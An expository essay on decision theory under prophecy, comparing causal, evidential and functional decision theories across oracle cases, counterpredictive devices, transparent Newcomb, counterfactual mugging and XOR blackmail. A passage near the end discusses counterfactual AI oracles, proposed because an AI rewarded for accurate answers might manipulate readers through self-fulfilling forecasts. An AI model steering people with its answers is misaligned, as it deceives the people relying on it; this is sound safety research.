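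Other versions of CDT give different advice. Stern compares two of them, Sobel's from 1980 and Lewis's from 1981, in a medical case with the same structure. Sobel's uses only the chances there would be if you performed each act, so for the pauper it would value buying at 9 and keeping your savings at 2, whatever the oracle announces. Lewis's version gives EDT's answer because it conditions on the act while taking into account everything you know, including that you will survive. Rabinowicz, whose *Letters From Long Ago* revisits his discussion of CDT with Lewis and Sobel in the early 1980s, accepts Strong Centering, and Gallow follows him.

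### The coin you leave on the table

In the Pauper's Problem, CDT supports whatever you expect to do. In Gallow's case Choosing the Chances, it opposes whatever you expect to do. A black coin and a white coin are in front of you, and you must flip one of them. If you flip the black one, you are also betting on heads:

| | Chance of heads | You get on heads | You get on tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip the black coin | 2/3 | +$90 | −$90 |
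| Flip the white coin | 1/3 | $0 | $0 |

Without an oracle, flipping the black coin is worth (2/3) × 90 − (1/3) × 90 = 30 dollars. But the oracle tells you that the coin you flip will land tails. EDT now values flipping the black coin at −90 and the white one at 0, so it recommends the white coin.

The oracle's announcement here is about whichever coin you flip. If you flip the white coin, the oracle said "tails" because the white coin lands tails, as it usually does. Nobody flips the black coin, so the oracle had no result to foresee for it, and you have learned nothing about how it would have landed. It would still have had a two-thirds chance of landing heads. This is why "the coin will land tails whatever you do" is not a good reason to agree with EDT here. It was a good reason to decline the bet in Foreknown Loss, where someone was going to flip the same coin whether or not you bet.

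If you do flip the black coin, the prophecy is about that coin and you lose $90. Let c now be your credence that you will flip the black coin. CDT values the white coin at 0 and the black coin at

U(black) = c × (−90) + (1 − c) × 30 = 30 − 120c

CDT therefore recommends the white coin if c is above 1/4 and the black coin if c is below 1/4. Suppose you initially thought you were equally likely to flip either coin. The white coin lands tails more often, so hearing "tails" lowers c to 1/3. That is still above 1/4, so CDT recommends the white coin. But once you expect to take this advice, c drops below 1/4 and CDT recommends the black coin.

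In Foreknown Loss, we could remove this kind of instability by holding the coin's result fixed. We can't do that here, because your choice affects which coin produces the result. Gallow again imagines watching a friend choose. Whichever coin she flips, the other option would have been better. If she flips the black coin, she loses $90 that she could have kept. If she flips the white coin, she passes up a bet worth $30 on average.

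An evidential decision theorist will reply that nobody who hears "tails" and flips the black coin wins. Suppose 900 people flip it, ignoring the oracle. About 600 of them hear "heads" and win $90, and about 300 hear "tails" and lose $90. The average gain across all 900 is $30, which is what you would give up by flipping the white coin, according to CDT. But you have heard "tails", so according to EDT you should compare yourself only with the 300 who lost. As in Mary's case, the two sides disagree about which group's results matter.

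### Holding the prophecy fixed

Some people find it obvious that you should treat a prophecy as settled when you decide what to do. Stern proposes a rule that does this, and leads up to it with a case that Gallow calls Future Medical Test. In this case, you would enjoy smoking but hate to get lung cancer. Smoking causes lung cancer only by blackening your lungs. The oracle tells you that, according to a future medical test, your lungs will blacken. Should you smoke?

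Stern thinks you clearly should smoke, because your lungs are going to blacken and smoking can't harm you in any other way, so you might as well enjoy it.

The rule has two steps. You begin with the credences that your ordinary evidence supports, leaving out the prophecy. Then you suppose that you perform the act and also that the foretold event happens, as though something outside the usual network of causes had brought about each of them. If F is the foretold event, the value of act A is

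S(A) = Σ C_A,F(w) · V(w)

where C_A,F(w) is the weight that world w gets when you suppose A and F together in this way. In the medical case, F is that your lungs blacken. You suppose F both when you consider smoking and when you consider not smoking, so your risk of cancer is the same either way. If we apply the rule to the pauper, it gives 10 for buying and 11 for keeping the savings, and for the two coins it gives −90 and 0. These are EDT's values.

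The rule doesn't always agree with EDT, though. Stern introduces it for cases like a second version of the medical test, in which a gene tends to blacken people's lungs but also makes them less susceptible to cancer. You know that your lungs will blacken, so if you don't smoke, you are more likely to have the gene. Under EDT, this is a reason not to smoke. It is also a reason under Hitchcock's rule of supposing the act before conditioning on the prophecy, although that rule recommends smoking in the first version. But smoking has no influence on your genes. Under Stern's rule, you suppose that your lungs blacken for reasons unconnected with your genes or your choice. Not smoking is then no longer evidence that you have the gene, and the rule recommends smoking.

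The oracle told you only that your lungs would blacken, not why, so you need a reason to suppose this. Stern borrows one from the philosopher Frank Ramsey, who thought that when people deliberate, they must treat their present choice as irrelevant to anything they regard as settled. For Ramsey, this meant the past, but an oracle can lead you to regard part of the future as settled too. While you deliberate, you can therefore ignore the possibility that smoking is what blackens your lungs, though Stern doesn't think you should actually believe that they will blacken for reasons unrelated to smoking.

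But smoking can give you cancer only if it blackens your lungs, so you would be ignoring the possibilities in which it harms you. In Gallow's version of the case, you are also very confident that nothing except smoking blackens lungs, so these are nearly all the possibilities you take seriously. Gallow imagines a friend who hears the prophecy, smokes, and dies of lung cancer, but would have lived if she hadn't smoked. She knew that her lungs would blacken, but not that they would blacken whatever she did.

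The gene case differs in this respect. Gallow considers a version in which a rare genetic condition blackens the lungs of anyone who has it, whether or not they smoke. If you find yourself not smoking, you probably have the condition, and smoking would have done no harm. If you find yourself smoking, you probably don't have it, and smoking is probably killing you. CDT's advice is therefore unstable, as it was with the coins.

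### A foretold choice between $1 and $100

Gallow's main objection to the rule uses a much simpler choice. You may take either $1 or $100, but not both, and the oracle tells you that you will take the $100. Taking the $1 would obviously be irrational. But to evaluate that option under Stern's rule, you have to suppose that you take only the $1 while holding fixed that you take only the $100. It is unclear what would happen in such an impossible situation, so the rule seems unable to assign a value to taking the $1 or to classify it as irrational.

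You might first suppose that the prophecy comes true and then suppose the act, which replaces any part of the prophecy that conflicts with it. If you suppose that you take the $100 and then that you take the $1, you end up with $1. That is the right answer, but Gallow points out that it depends on holding fixed only what the oracle explicitly said. You can also infer from the prophecy that you will be $100 richer in ten minutes. If you hold that fixed too, supposing that you take the $1 doesn't remove it. You then imagine taking the $1 and somehow becoming $100 richer, so both options have the same value and the rule permits you to take the $1.

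Counting only the oracle's explicit words as foreknowledge doesn't solve this. Suppose the oracle had said "In ten minutes, you will be $100 richer" without mentioning your choice. This prophecy is compatible with your taking the $1, so you would keep it fixed, and both options would again be worth $100.

Holding a prophecy fixed works well for the coin in Foreknown Loss because the coin would land the same way whatever you did. It fails here because the money you end up with depends entirely on what you take. The rule still holds the outcome fixed in both cases, as long as the oracle has announced it.

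### Can you reason your way out of a prophecy?

Suppose the oracle tells you that you will take the $1. Gallow says you should still take the $100, because the prophecy hasn't changed what you want or what each choice would get you. If the prophecy is accurate, you are going to choose irrationally, but people often know that they will act irrationally. Gallow gives the example of someone who has an important meeting but knows he will sleep in. He tells himself that the meeting is his only reason to get up, and that since he is going to miss it anyway, he may as well stay in bed. This is a bad argument, because his only grounds for believing he will miss the meeting is his knowledge that he won't get up.

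Suppose you take the $1 and say you had no alternative, because you knew you would take it. Gallow replies that what you knew was not inevitable. If you had taken the $100, either the oracle would have announced something else or its announcement would have been false. Either way, you would not have known that you were going to take the $1.

Gallow also describes how you could have avoided it. You could have started to deliberate, seriously considered choosing the $100, and formed an intention to take it. As you watched yourself reach for the money, you would have become more confident that you would succeed, and so less confident that the oracle had been right. By the end, you would have been nearly certain that the oracle was wrong or that you had misremembered the prophecy.

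On this view, rational deliberation can defeat foreknowledge, and you shouldn't rely on knowledge that would disappear if you deliberated well. Gallow applies this to the smoker too. If only smoking blackens lungs, then finding that you have decided not to smoke is evidence that the prophecy was wrong. The pauper, by contrast, could survive without armour, so deciding not to buy any gives her little reason to doubt the oracle, and she can go on believing while she deliberates that she will survive. The same is true of the two coins, because either can land tails.

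You can escape a prophecy this way only if you have some doubt about it. If you are certain that the oracle is correct and that you have remembered its words, your credence that you will take the $100 is zero, and conditioning on further evidence can't raise it. EDT then can't evaluate taking the $100, because its formula divides by that credence. If you have even a tiny doubt, EDT values the $100 at 100 and the $1 at 1. CDT gives these values even if you have no doubt, because it can give weight to a world you are certain isn't actual.

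If the oracle is infallible and we hold the past fixed, as Fischer does, the outcome is inevitable. No possible world contains both the announcement that you will take the $1 and your taking the $100, so after that announcement you can't take the $100. But an agent who is merely certain that the oracle is right has no reason to think she is unable to take it.

### What the fatalist gets right

Stern, in *The Chances of Choices*, replies that Gallow has applied the rule to cases it doesn't cover. The rule is for agents making a genuine choice. If you are certain that the oracle's news is true because of the very choice you are making, you aren't making a genuine one, and the standards of practical rationality don't apply to you. It therefore doesn't matter what you do, and the rule doesn't give you permission to take the $1.

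Stern supports this with a principle called Chance Indifference, on which you have a genuine choice only if you have the same chance of taking each option. For example, an oracle tells a pregnant woman that her baby will be underweight. Smoking can cause this, and so can a genetic condition that is more dangerous for the baby. She doesn't like smoking, but given the prophecy, her baby is less likely to have the condition if she smokes. EDT can therefore recommend smoking, even though it doesn't affect the baby's genes. If her own choice causes the low weight, the prophecy raises the chance that she smokes above one half, so her choice isn't genuine. Stern concludes that she should consider only the possibility that something independent of her choice makes the baby underweight, in which case she has no reason to smoke.

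This reply avoids the absurd permission, but only by giving up advice that seems easy to give. Someone who hears that she will take the $1 can still ask what to do, and "take the $100" is a good answer. Chance Indifference is also very demanding, since most people already lean one way when they face a decision. Stern admits the principle may be naive and suggests that rejecting it could lead to a new argument against CDT's recommendations.

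Cases without an oracle provide a better defence of Stern's rule. Suppose a test shows that your lungs are already black, and you know that black lungs stay black. You consult a medical study whose model covers only the state of your lungs after you decide whether to smoke. In that model, your evidence seems to be about an effect of your choice. Stern says that you should hold the blackening fixed, which is clearly right because your lungs will be black whether or not you smoke. The rule is reliable when, as here, the outcome is both known and inevitable.

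The fatalist can also make her case without claiming that anything is inevitable. The pauper is certain that she will survive, so she can correctly reason, "If I don't buy the armour, I will survive and keep my savings." This conditional is about what is true if she in fact doesn't buy it, and it doesn't imply that someone who bought the armour would have survived without it. Gallow's examples refute the claim that the pauper will survive no matter what she does, but not the claim that, given everything she knows, keeping her savings would be better news than buying armour. EDT needs only the second claim to recommend going into battle without armour, and a causal decision theorist has to argue separately that good news is not a reason to act.

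## What can an oracle say when hearing it changes the choice?

Before the oracle tells the pauper that she will survive, it has to know how she would respond to hearing this, because hearing a prediction can change a person's choice and so make the prediction false. An oracle that never speaks falsely needs a consistent announcement, which is a prediction that would come true if the agent were told it. There may be exactly one, several, or none.

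### Four ways of responding to the oracle

We can check every case of Mary's bet on the Yankees or the Red Sox. Suppose the oracle may say "you will win", say "you will lose" or stay silent before each game. Suppose also that Mary's bet depends only on what she hears. She can respond to the two announcements in four ways. The last two columns list the announcements that would come true.

| Bet after "win" | Bet after "lose" | If the Yankees win | If the Red Sox win |
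|---|---|---|---|
| Yankees | Yankees | "win" | "lose" |
| Red Sox | Red Sox | "lose" | "win" |
| Yankees | Red Sox | "win" or "lose" | neither |
| Red Sox | Yankees | neither | "win" or "lose" |

In the last row, suppose the Yankees are going to win. If the oracle says "you will win", Mary backs the Red Sox and loses. If it says "you will lose", she backs the Yankees and wins. Either announcement would be false, so the oracle has to stay silent. Leong uses this combination to show that a person's betting habits limit what an oracle can tell her.

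The signs used earlier for the announcement (A), the bet (B) and the game (G) explain the pattern. An announcement is true when A × B × G = +1. If Mary always makes the same bet, B and G don't depend on A, so exactly one value of A makes the product +1. If she backs the Yankees after "win" and the Red Sox after "lose", B equals A, so A × B is +1 and the product is G. Either announcement would then be true if the Yankees win and false if the Red Sox win. If she responds the other way round, A × B is −1, and either announcement would be true if the Red Sox win and false if the Yankees win.

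In Arntzenius's story, the oracle speaks before every game, and each team wins some games. So if Mary always responds to a given prediction in the same way, she must back the same team every time. A follower of EDT fits the story because she always backs the Red Sox.

A follower of CDT may not fit it. Suppose she starts out expecting to back the Yankees and reconsiders only once after either announcement. Under CDT, she should stay with the Yankees after "you will win" and switch to the Red Sox after "you will lose". This is the third row, so the oracle can't truthfully make either announcement before the 10% of games that the Red Sox win. If she starts out expecting to back the Red Sox, the last row applies, and the oracle can't truthfully make either one before the 90% that the Yankees win.

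When both announcements would come true, the oracle can truthfully make either one, and its choice determines whether Mary gains or loses money. In the third row, if the Yankees win, she gains $1 after "you will win" and loses $1 after "you will lose". In the last row, if the Red Sox win, she gains or loses $2, again depending on the announcement.

Mary can also learn from the oracle's silence, provided she knows that it speaks whenever it truthfully can. In the last row, silence means that the Yankees will win, so she should bet on them and collect $1. Nothing she does can make the silence false. But either announcement means that the Red Sox will win, even though they win only 10% of all games.

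### When the oracle can choose a number

An oracle that can announce probabilities sometimes has a consistent announcement where one limited to "win" and "lose" has none. Economists discovered this while arguing about public forecasts. In 1928 Oskar Morgenstern argued that economic forecasting was impossible, because people would react to a published forecast and so change what it was about. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, set out the answer that Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani gave in 1954, as Herbert Simon did separately in the same year. Let ŷ be a forecast between 0 and 1, and let R(ŷ) be the outcome, on the same scale, that results from publishing it. A correct public forecast is one for which

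ŷ = R(ŷ)

If R is continuous, so that it never jumps as the forecast changes, there is always at least one forecast that equals the outcome it produces. The outcome can't be below the forecast when the forecast is 0, or above it when the forecast is 1, so the two must be equal at some forecast from 0 to 1.

Suppose again that the Yankees will win, and let the oracle announce a probability q that Mary will win her bet. Suppose she then backs the Yankees with probability 1 − q, so a higher q makes her more likely to back the Red Sox. Her chance of winning is 1 − q, which equals q when q is one half, so the oracle can consistently announce "You have a 50% chance of winning." But if she backs the Red Sox whenever q is at least one half and the Yankees whenever it is lower, her chance of winning is 0 in the first case and 1 in the second, so it never equals q. The theorem doesn't apply here because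 her response jumps at one half.

The theorem also doesn't determine how many correct forecasts there are. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory*, describes a founder who asks an oracle how likely her startup is to succeed. Her investors will also read the answer. Announcing 0.1 would make 0.1 correct, and the same is true of 0.8 and 0.9. The oracle has to pick one, and Heitzig points out that "choosing among them is an act", since the choice affects whether the company survives.

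Heitzig proposes that the oracle announce a set of probabilities instead. Let f(C′) be the startup's probability of success if people act on the set C′. The announced set C should satisfy

C = { f(C′) : C′ ⊆ C }

The announced set, C, should contain exactly the probabilities that could result from people adopting some part of C, or none of it, and acting on that. Heitzig proves that there is always a smallest set of this kind and suggests announcing it, which leaves the oracle no choice to make, though someone still has to choose the rule. In Heitzig's worked example, the startup has a 40% chance if the oracle gives no answer. The smallest set then includes 10% but omits 80% and 90%. A second rule gives everything from 10% to 90%, and Heitzig leaves open which rule is better.

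### Devices that do the opposite

Mary's last two ways of responding leave the oracle with nothing it can say for only one result of the game. Ismael (2019), in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, discusses a device that always leaves the oracle with nothing it can say. The device is a box that flashes red if you feed it the prediction that it will flash green, and flashes green if you feed it the prediction that it will flash red. Anyone who can write a simple computer program can make one.

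The device seems to conflict with determinism, the view that the laws of nature and the complete state of the universe at one time fix everything that happens later. In 1814 Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence that knew the laws and the state of every particle, and could therefore predict the whole future. If this intelligence had to tell the device its prediction, it seems the prediction would have to be right and the device would have to prove it wrong.

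Ismael answers that determinism doesn't guarantee that anything inside the universe could know enough to make the prediction. In Newton's physics, no list of past events is enough to fix what happens next, because some further object might exert a force that changes it. You would also have to know that the list is complete, which Ismael argues nobody inside the universe can learn by collecting more facts. In special relativity, nothing travels faster than light, so only events within a certain region can affect what the device does. That region is always larger than the region that can affect an earlier prediction, so some influences can reach the device without having reached the predictor before it made the prediction.

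Even a predictor that is missing no information faces another problem, which Ismael calls interference. The prediction is one of the causes of the flash, so the predictor must work out what it will announce before it can work out what the device will do. Each answer gives it a reason to change the announcement. Ismael (2024), in *Author Response to Commentaries*, distinguishes interference from ignorance, as when something blocks your view, and from disturbance, as when you let air out of a tyre by measuring its pressure. Unlike the colour of the flash, the facts in those cases don't depend on what you say about them.

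Interference can also leave more than one true answer. If you ask an oracle whether its next answer will be "no", neither "yes" nor "no" is correct. But if you ask whether its next answer will be "yes", both are correct, and Ismael notes that the oracle can then choose whichever has the effects it prefers. She thinks decisions work in much the same way. When you ask yourself what you will decide, your conclusion can't be wrong, because it is the decision.

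Rummens and Cuypers (2009), in *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability*, express the problem as an equation. Let P be the revealed prediction and A the action, each either 0 or 1. A successful prediction requires P = A. A contrary agent makes A = not-P, so the predictor has to solve P = not-P, which has no solution. If the agent always does what is predicted, the equation becomes P = P, and either prediction succeeds.

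Rummens and Cuypers then suppose that the predictor prints 0 whenever it can't find a solution. The contrary agent will then do 1. The predictor can work this out too, but if it printed 1, that would also be wrong. Rummens later adds, in *The Roots of the Paradox of Predictability* (2022), that the predictor could store the correct answer in its memory as long as it didn't reveal it. Newcomb's predictor does keep its forecast secret, so even a contrary agent can't stop it from forecasting correctly.

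The philosopher Alvin Goldman imagined a person who reads a complete and accurate book of his own life. Rummens and Cuypers agree that such a book could exist in some deterministic universe, but every sentence in it would have to remain true after he read it. They regard this as a "quirky exception". The laws of nature don't guarantee that there is always a sentence that would remain true once he read it.

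### What does the impossibility show?

Garrett and Joaquin (2021) argue in *Ismael on the Paradox of Predictability* that we can solve the puzzle without denying that Laplace's intelligence could exist. Suppose someone tells you, "I correctly predict that you will have eggs for breakfast tomorrow, and because you have heard this you will choose not to have them." This is inconsistent, though it involves neither an oracle nor determinism. Similarly, if a device built to defy predictions hears one and works properly, the prediction can't be correct, and no further explanation is needed. *Free Will and the Paradox of Predictability* (2024) also concludes that the puzzle has no implications for whether deterministic systems are predictable.

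In *Laws, Melodies, and the Paradox of Predictability*, Chris Dorst accepts that the combination is logically impossible but still asks why. Limits on knowledge don't seem to be the reason. An agent in a Newtonian universe might gather every relevant fact, tire of looking and correctly guess that there are no more. Dorst also imagines a universe like John Conway's *Game of Life*, a grid whose squares fill and empty according to simple rules, with clearly labelled edges. An inhabitant could explore the whole grid and work out its complete state at some past time. In both universes the agent has all the information that Ismael thought was unavailable, and the device still defeats the announced prediction.

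Dorst's explanation relies on Humeanism, the view that laws of nature are summaries of everything that ever happens. On this view, what the device does later helps determine what the laws are. If the device falsifies a prediction calculated correctly from the right starting conditions, the predictor must have been wrong about the laws. Dorst admits that the explanation works only if there are no facts yet about what the device will do, which many philosophers of time deny.

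The lucky guess is a good objection to the part of Ismael's account that relies on missing information, but it does less damage to her point about interference. In a deterministic universe, the complete state also fixes what the predictor announces. A predictor that guessed this state correctly might work out both its own announcement and the opposite flash, as in the case where it prints 0 by default. But a predictor that has to announce whatever flash it calculates can't calculate the right one, because the flash would never match the announcement.

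Limiting correctness to the actual world doesn't help the oracle here. If it tells a working device what the device will do, the prediction is false in the actual world. So even an inerrant oracle, which might have been wrong in every other world, has to stay silent.

### Nesov on where the prediction must hold

Leong holds that a prediction has to be true only in the actual world. Nesov suggested in the comments that it has to apply only to the world where the oracle delivers it, which might not be the actual one. In his example, an oracle delivers a prediction and then takes 100 units of utility from the agent, who can't refuse. Nesov says the agent should aim to make it impossible for the oracle to deliver a correct prediction, so that the situation in which the agent hears one and loses the utility is never actual.

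If the oracle predicts only the agent's own action, she can leave it with nothing true to say by always doing the opposite. Mary can do this only for some games, because no way of responding silences the oracle whichever team wins. Assuming each unit is worth a dollar and the oracle speaks whenever it truthfully can, always backing the Yankees means she pays before every game and loses an average of $99.30. If she backs the Red Sox after "win" and the Yankees after "lose" or silence, she pays only before the 10% of games that the Red Sox win. Her average loss is then between $8.90 and $9.30, depending on what the oracle chooses to say. This strategy works only if she would really follow it after hearing a prediction, when she could no longer avoid the fee.

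Leong preferred Nesov's wording and added it to the post, but Nesov then pointed out a flaw in it. Suppose Mary would back the Yankees if she heard "you will win". We can imagine one world where she hears this and backs the Yankees, and another where she hears it and backs the Red Sox. The prediction has to be true only in the first world, which Nesov calls "relatively actual" because it would be the actual world if the oracle delivered the prediction. With this correction, his principle is the same as the test for a consistent announcement.

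An agent who is still deliberating doesn't know which world is actual. Nesov argues that if she knows where the prediction might fail, she can "play chicken" with the oracle by choosing an act that would make it wrong, and that if she doesn't know, it is unclear how she can use the prediction to compare her options. He therefore suggests that she assume the prediction is correct in every world she considers. He thinks this is no stranger than what she already does when she imagines making several different choices, though she will make only one.

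The stipulation is coherent if it concerns epistemically possible worlds and the prediction leaves Mary's choice open. EDT treats "you will win" this way, which amounts to assuming that the oracle is certainly correct.

Requiring the oracle's prediction to hold whichever team Mary bets on becomes incoherent if her other information is too specific. If the oracle tells her she will win her bet and she also knows that the Yankees will win, there is no world in which she backs the Red Sox and the prediction is true. The same problem arises if the oracle predicts the choice itself, such as whether you will take $1 or $100. An agent can keep such a prediction true only by refusing to consider the other option.

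Nesov's argument also gives her no more than a reason to regard certain worlds as possible. It doesn't show that the prediction would have been true if she had chosen differently, so a causal decision theorist can still deny that it would have been.

We also cannot extend the stipulation to every announcement the oracle might make. Nesov applies it only to worlds that differ in what the agent decides, not to worlds that differ in what the oracle says. If Mary responds as in the last row and the Yankees are going to win, neither announcement can be true, whatever we stipulate. Another commenter notes that an oracle might look for a consistent announcement by simulating Mary's response to each candidate. The simulated Mary would then sometimes hear a false prediction from what seemed to be an oracle.

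### An oracle that is right when nobody listens

One proposal for artificial intelligence (AI) avoids the need for a consistent announcement. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, worry that an AI rewarded for accurate answers might use them to manipulate its readers. They propose a counterfactual oracle. An automated system occasionally hides the AI's answer, waits for the outcome and rewards the AI for accuracy. Otherwise, people read the answer and the AI gets no reward. If F is the quantity to be predicted and E is the event that nobody reads the answer, the AI does best by reporting E(F | E), the expected value of F given E, so its answer has to be right only in worlds where nobody reads it.

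A counterfactual oracle predicts what would happen if nobody saw its answer, which removes the incentive to give self-fulfilling answers. This also suits warnings, which *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) notes we want to be self-negating. But Heitzig objects that someone who reads the answer knows she isn't in the world it describes. In an experiment by Armstrong and O'Rourke, a company's profit after a public forecast is 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the forecast. If the company would have made 6, the counterfactual oracle predicts 6 and the company makes 7.8. The only forecast that would come true once published is 10.5. Adding a second counterfactual oracle can lead both to predict 10.5. Rubi and Johannes, in *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, point out that each oracle would assume that people can't see its own answer but can see the other's. If either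 forecast would affect the company in the same way, the two predictions match only at 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. Where several forecasts would come true if published, the two oracles could settle on any of them, including a harmful one.

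## What if the prediction concerns a situation that never arises?

A counterfactual oracle predicts what would happen if nobody read its answer, so the people who do read it can't check it against what happens. Conditional predictions, which are about what you would do in a certain situation, raise the same difficulty. For example, a predictor might predict that you would take both of Newcomb's boxes if you saw a million dollars in the large one. The predictor can act on this prediction even if you never see the million dollars, and its action may be the reason you don't.

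If a prediction is about what you would do in a situation that never arises, it is unclear what makes it correct in the actual world. We could treat it like a bet that is called off unless the situation arises, so that it is wrong only if the situation arises and you act differently. A predictor could then avoid every mistake by keeping people out of the situations its predictions are about. Or we could treat the prediction as a claim about you that is true or false whether or not the situation arises. Decision theorists' thought experiments about conditional predictions require this second reading.

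### A full box in plain view

*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) discusses a version of Newcomb's problem, credited there to Gary Drescher, in which both boxes are transparent. The small box holds $1,000. The predictor puts $1,000,000 in the large box if and only if she predicts that you would take only the large box on seeing both full. You see that both are full and must decide whether to take the small box as well.

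EDT and CDT both recommend taking the small box as well. You already know what the boxes contain, so however accurate the predictor is, taking both is worth $1,001,000 and leaving the small one is worth $1,000,000. (If you were certain that the predictor was right, seeing the full box would make you certain that you were going to leave the small one, and EDT could not evaluate taking both.) But a good predictor who knows that you follow either theory will usually leave the large box empty.

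Schwarz's *On Functional Decision Theory* describes the problem without the words "on seeing both boxes full", so the demon simply predicts whether you will take one box or two. You could then defeat the demon by doing the opposite of whatever the large box indicates, like the device that flashes the wrong colour. A policy is a rule for what you will do in each situation you might face. The table shows, for each of four policies, how a predictor who never errs could leave the large box.

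| If the large box is full, you take | If it is empty, you take | Drescher's version | Schwarz's version |
|---|---|---|---|
| one | one | full | full |
| one | both | full | full or empty |
| both | both | empty | empty |
| both | one | empty | neither |

Drescher's predictor always has exactly one correct option. In the last row, she leaves the large box empty because you would take both if it were full. You then take only the empty box, but she is still right, because her prediction was about a situation that never arose.

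If a predictor left the large box empty for everyone, nobody would ever see it full, so nobody's choice could prove her wrong. But she would still be wrong about everyone who would have taken only the large box had they seen the million in it. To reward those people, she has to know how they would respond to the million before she shows it to them.

### Choosing the output of a calculation

Yudkowsky and Soares think you should leave the small box, and they propose functional decision theory (FDT) to explain why. Under FDT, you should choose as if you were setting the output of your decision procedure wherever something runs it or accurately models it. They compare you and the predictor to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both adding 6288 and 1048. Neither affects the other, but if both work, both will show 7336. Likewise, if the predictor models your reasoning accurately,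 then when you imagine reaching a different conclusion, you should imagine her model reaching it too.

In simplified notation, the value of act a after observation x is

F(a) = E(V | do(D(x) = a))

D(x) is the output of your decision procedure when you observe x, V is the value of the outcome, and E is the expected value. The "do" means you set this output to a and change only what depends on it. Under CDT, you set your physical act instead, which leaves the earlier prediction unchanged.

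Suppose the predictor is 99% accurate and you would take both boxes if the large one were empty. If your procedure's output on seeing a full box is to leave the small one, your expected payoff is

0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 1,000 = 990,010

If its output is to take both, your expected payoff is

0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000

The second sum is strange because it gives 99% of the weight to worlds where the box is empty, even though you are looking at a full one. Under FDT, the observation determines which output you are choosing but doesn't rule out the worlds where the box is empty.

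Yudkowsky and Soares argue that many people already accept this reasoning in a story by the philosopher Derek Parfit. You are dying in a desert, and a driver will take you to the city only if she predicts that you would pay her $1,000 once you got there. When you arrive, you have nothing to gain by paying, so EDT and CDT recommend keeping the money. A driver who foresees this leaves you in the desert. The problem has the same structure as the transparent boxes, but people who would take both boxes often think they should pay the driver. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest this may be because refusing to pay betrays someone who saved your life. If so, the intuition is partly moral, so it gives less support to a theory about getting what you want.

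Updateless decision theory (UDT) is a close relative of FDT that grew out of a proposal by Dai (2009), in *Towards a New Decision Theory*. In the later version that McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, sets out, you score whole policies:

EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) · U(E)

Here f is a policy, E is a possible course of events, M(f, E) is the probability of E if you follow f, and U(E) is its value. You find the policy with the highest score and do what it prescribes for the situation you are in. Your observations determine which part of the policy you carry out, but they don't change the scores. Yudkowsky and Soares also prefer to state FDT in terms of policies, though they say this makes no difference in the cases they discuss.

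### A coin that has already landed

In the transparent-box problem, the million is in front of you, but *Counterfactual Mugging* (Nesov, 2009) describes a case where the reward is in a world you know isn't actual. Omega, who is completely honest and can predict what you would do, has tossed a fair coin. It landed tails, so Omega asks you for $100. If it had landed heads, Omega would have given you $10,000, but only if you would have paid the $100 on tails. You hear about this arrangement only after the toss, and you will never meet Omega again.

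Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth

0.5 × (−100) + 0.5 × 10,000 = 4,950

and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. After the toss, paying costs you $100 and gets you nothing. EDT and CDT therefore both recommend refusing, as LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging* notes, although either would have recommended agreeing to the deal in advance. UDT recommends paying.

Omega doesn't have to be especially accurate for this. A policy of paying costs $50 on average and gains $50 for each percentage point it adds to the chance that Omega predicts payment. Paying is therefore the better policy if it raises that chance by more than one point.

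However, Omega needs to predict what you would have done on tails only when the coin lands heads. When it lands tails, Omega can ask and see what you do. This goes beyond counterfactual correctness, because Omega has to be right in a world where the coin landed heads, about a choice you never face there. If Omega were reliable only in the actual world, where the coin landed tails, even UDT would give you no reason to pay.

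An infallible predictor also has different effects in the two problems. If an infallible predictor has filled the transparent box, there is no possible world in which you see the million and take both boxes, so nobody gets $1,001,000. But you can refuse to pay an infallible Omega after the coin lands tails. You keep your $100, and your refusal means only that Omega would have given you nothing if the coin had landed heads.

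### A truthful letter about termites

EDT and CDT agree in both of these problems. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) describes a problem in which they disagree, which Yudkowsky and Soares retell as "XOR blackmail". (XOR, or "exclusive or", means that exactly one of two statements is true.) You have heard a rumour that your house has termites, which would cost you $1,000,000. A predictor known for her honesty finds out whether the rumour is true and predicts whether you would pay her $1,000 if she sent you a letter asking for it. She sends the letter if and only if either you have termites or you will pay on receiving it, but not both. The letter explains all this.

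Suppose the chance of termites is 1% and the predictor never errs. The two policies then lead to these results:

| Policy | No termites (99%) | Termites (1%) | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay if the letter comes | letter comes, you lose $1,000 | no letter, you lose $1,000,000 | $10,990 |
| Refuse if the letter comes | no letter, you lose nothing | letter comes, you lose $1,000,000 | $10,000 |

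Your policy affects when the letter comes but not how often you have termites. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020) also concludes that refusing is better, though its equation includes the $1,000 payment even when no letter comes, which would make the average cost of paying $11,000. The difference is much larger with Soares and Fallenstein's original figures. Their agent is a share-trading program that faces a 0.4% risk of losing $150 million in a scandal and receives a demand for $100 million. On average, paying costs it $100.2 million and refusing costs it $0.6 million.

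Once you have the letter, though, EDT recommends paying. If you pay, you can be certain that you have no termites and lose only $1,000. If you refuse, you can be certain that you have them and lose $1,000,000. CDT recommends refusing because paying won't get rid of any termites. FDT also recommends refusing, but its reasoning is different. Suppose you have termites, receive the letter and refuse to pay. The three theories differ about what to change when you suppose that you had paid:

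| Theory | What changes | Letter | Termites | You lose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | the termites | comes, and is true | no | $1,000 |
| CDT | the letter's truth | comes, but is false | yes | $1,001,000 |
| FDT | whether the letter comes | doesn't come | yes | $1,000,000 |

These are the same three possibilities as in Mary's bet, where the game, the announcement's truth or the announcement itself could change. EDT requires the predictor to be certain to be correct, so that the letter is true in every world you still consider possible. CDT doesn't require the letter to be true in the world where you pay. Yudkowsky and Soares object that using CDT means imagining a mistake by a predictor who never makes any, but a causal decision theorist can again reply that the predictor never errs in the actual world. FDT requires the predictor to be right about how you would respond to the letter, including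 in worlds where she doesn't send it.

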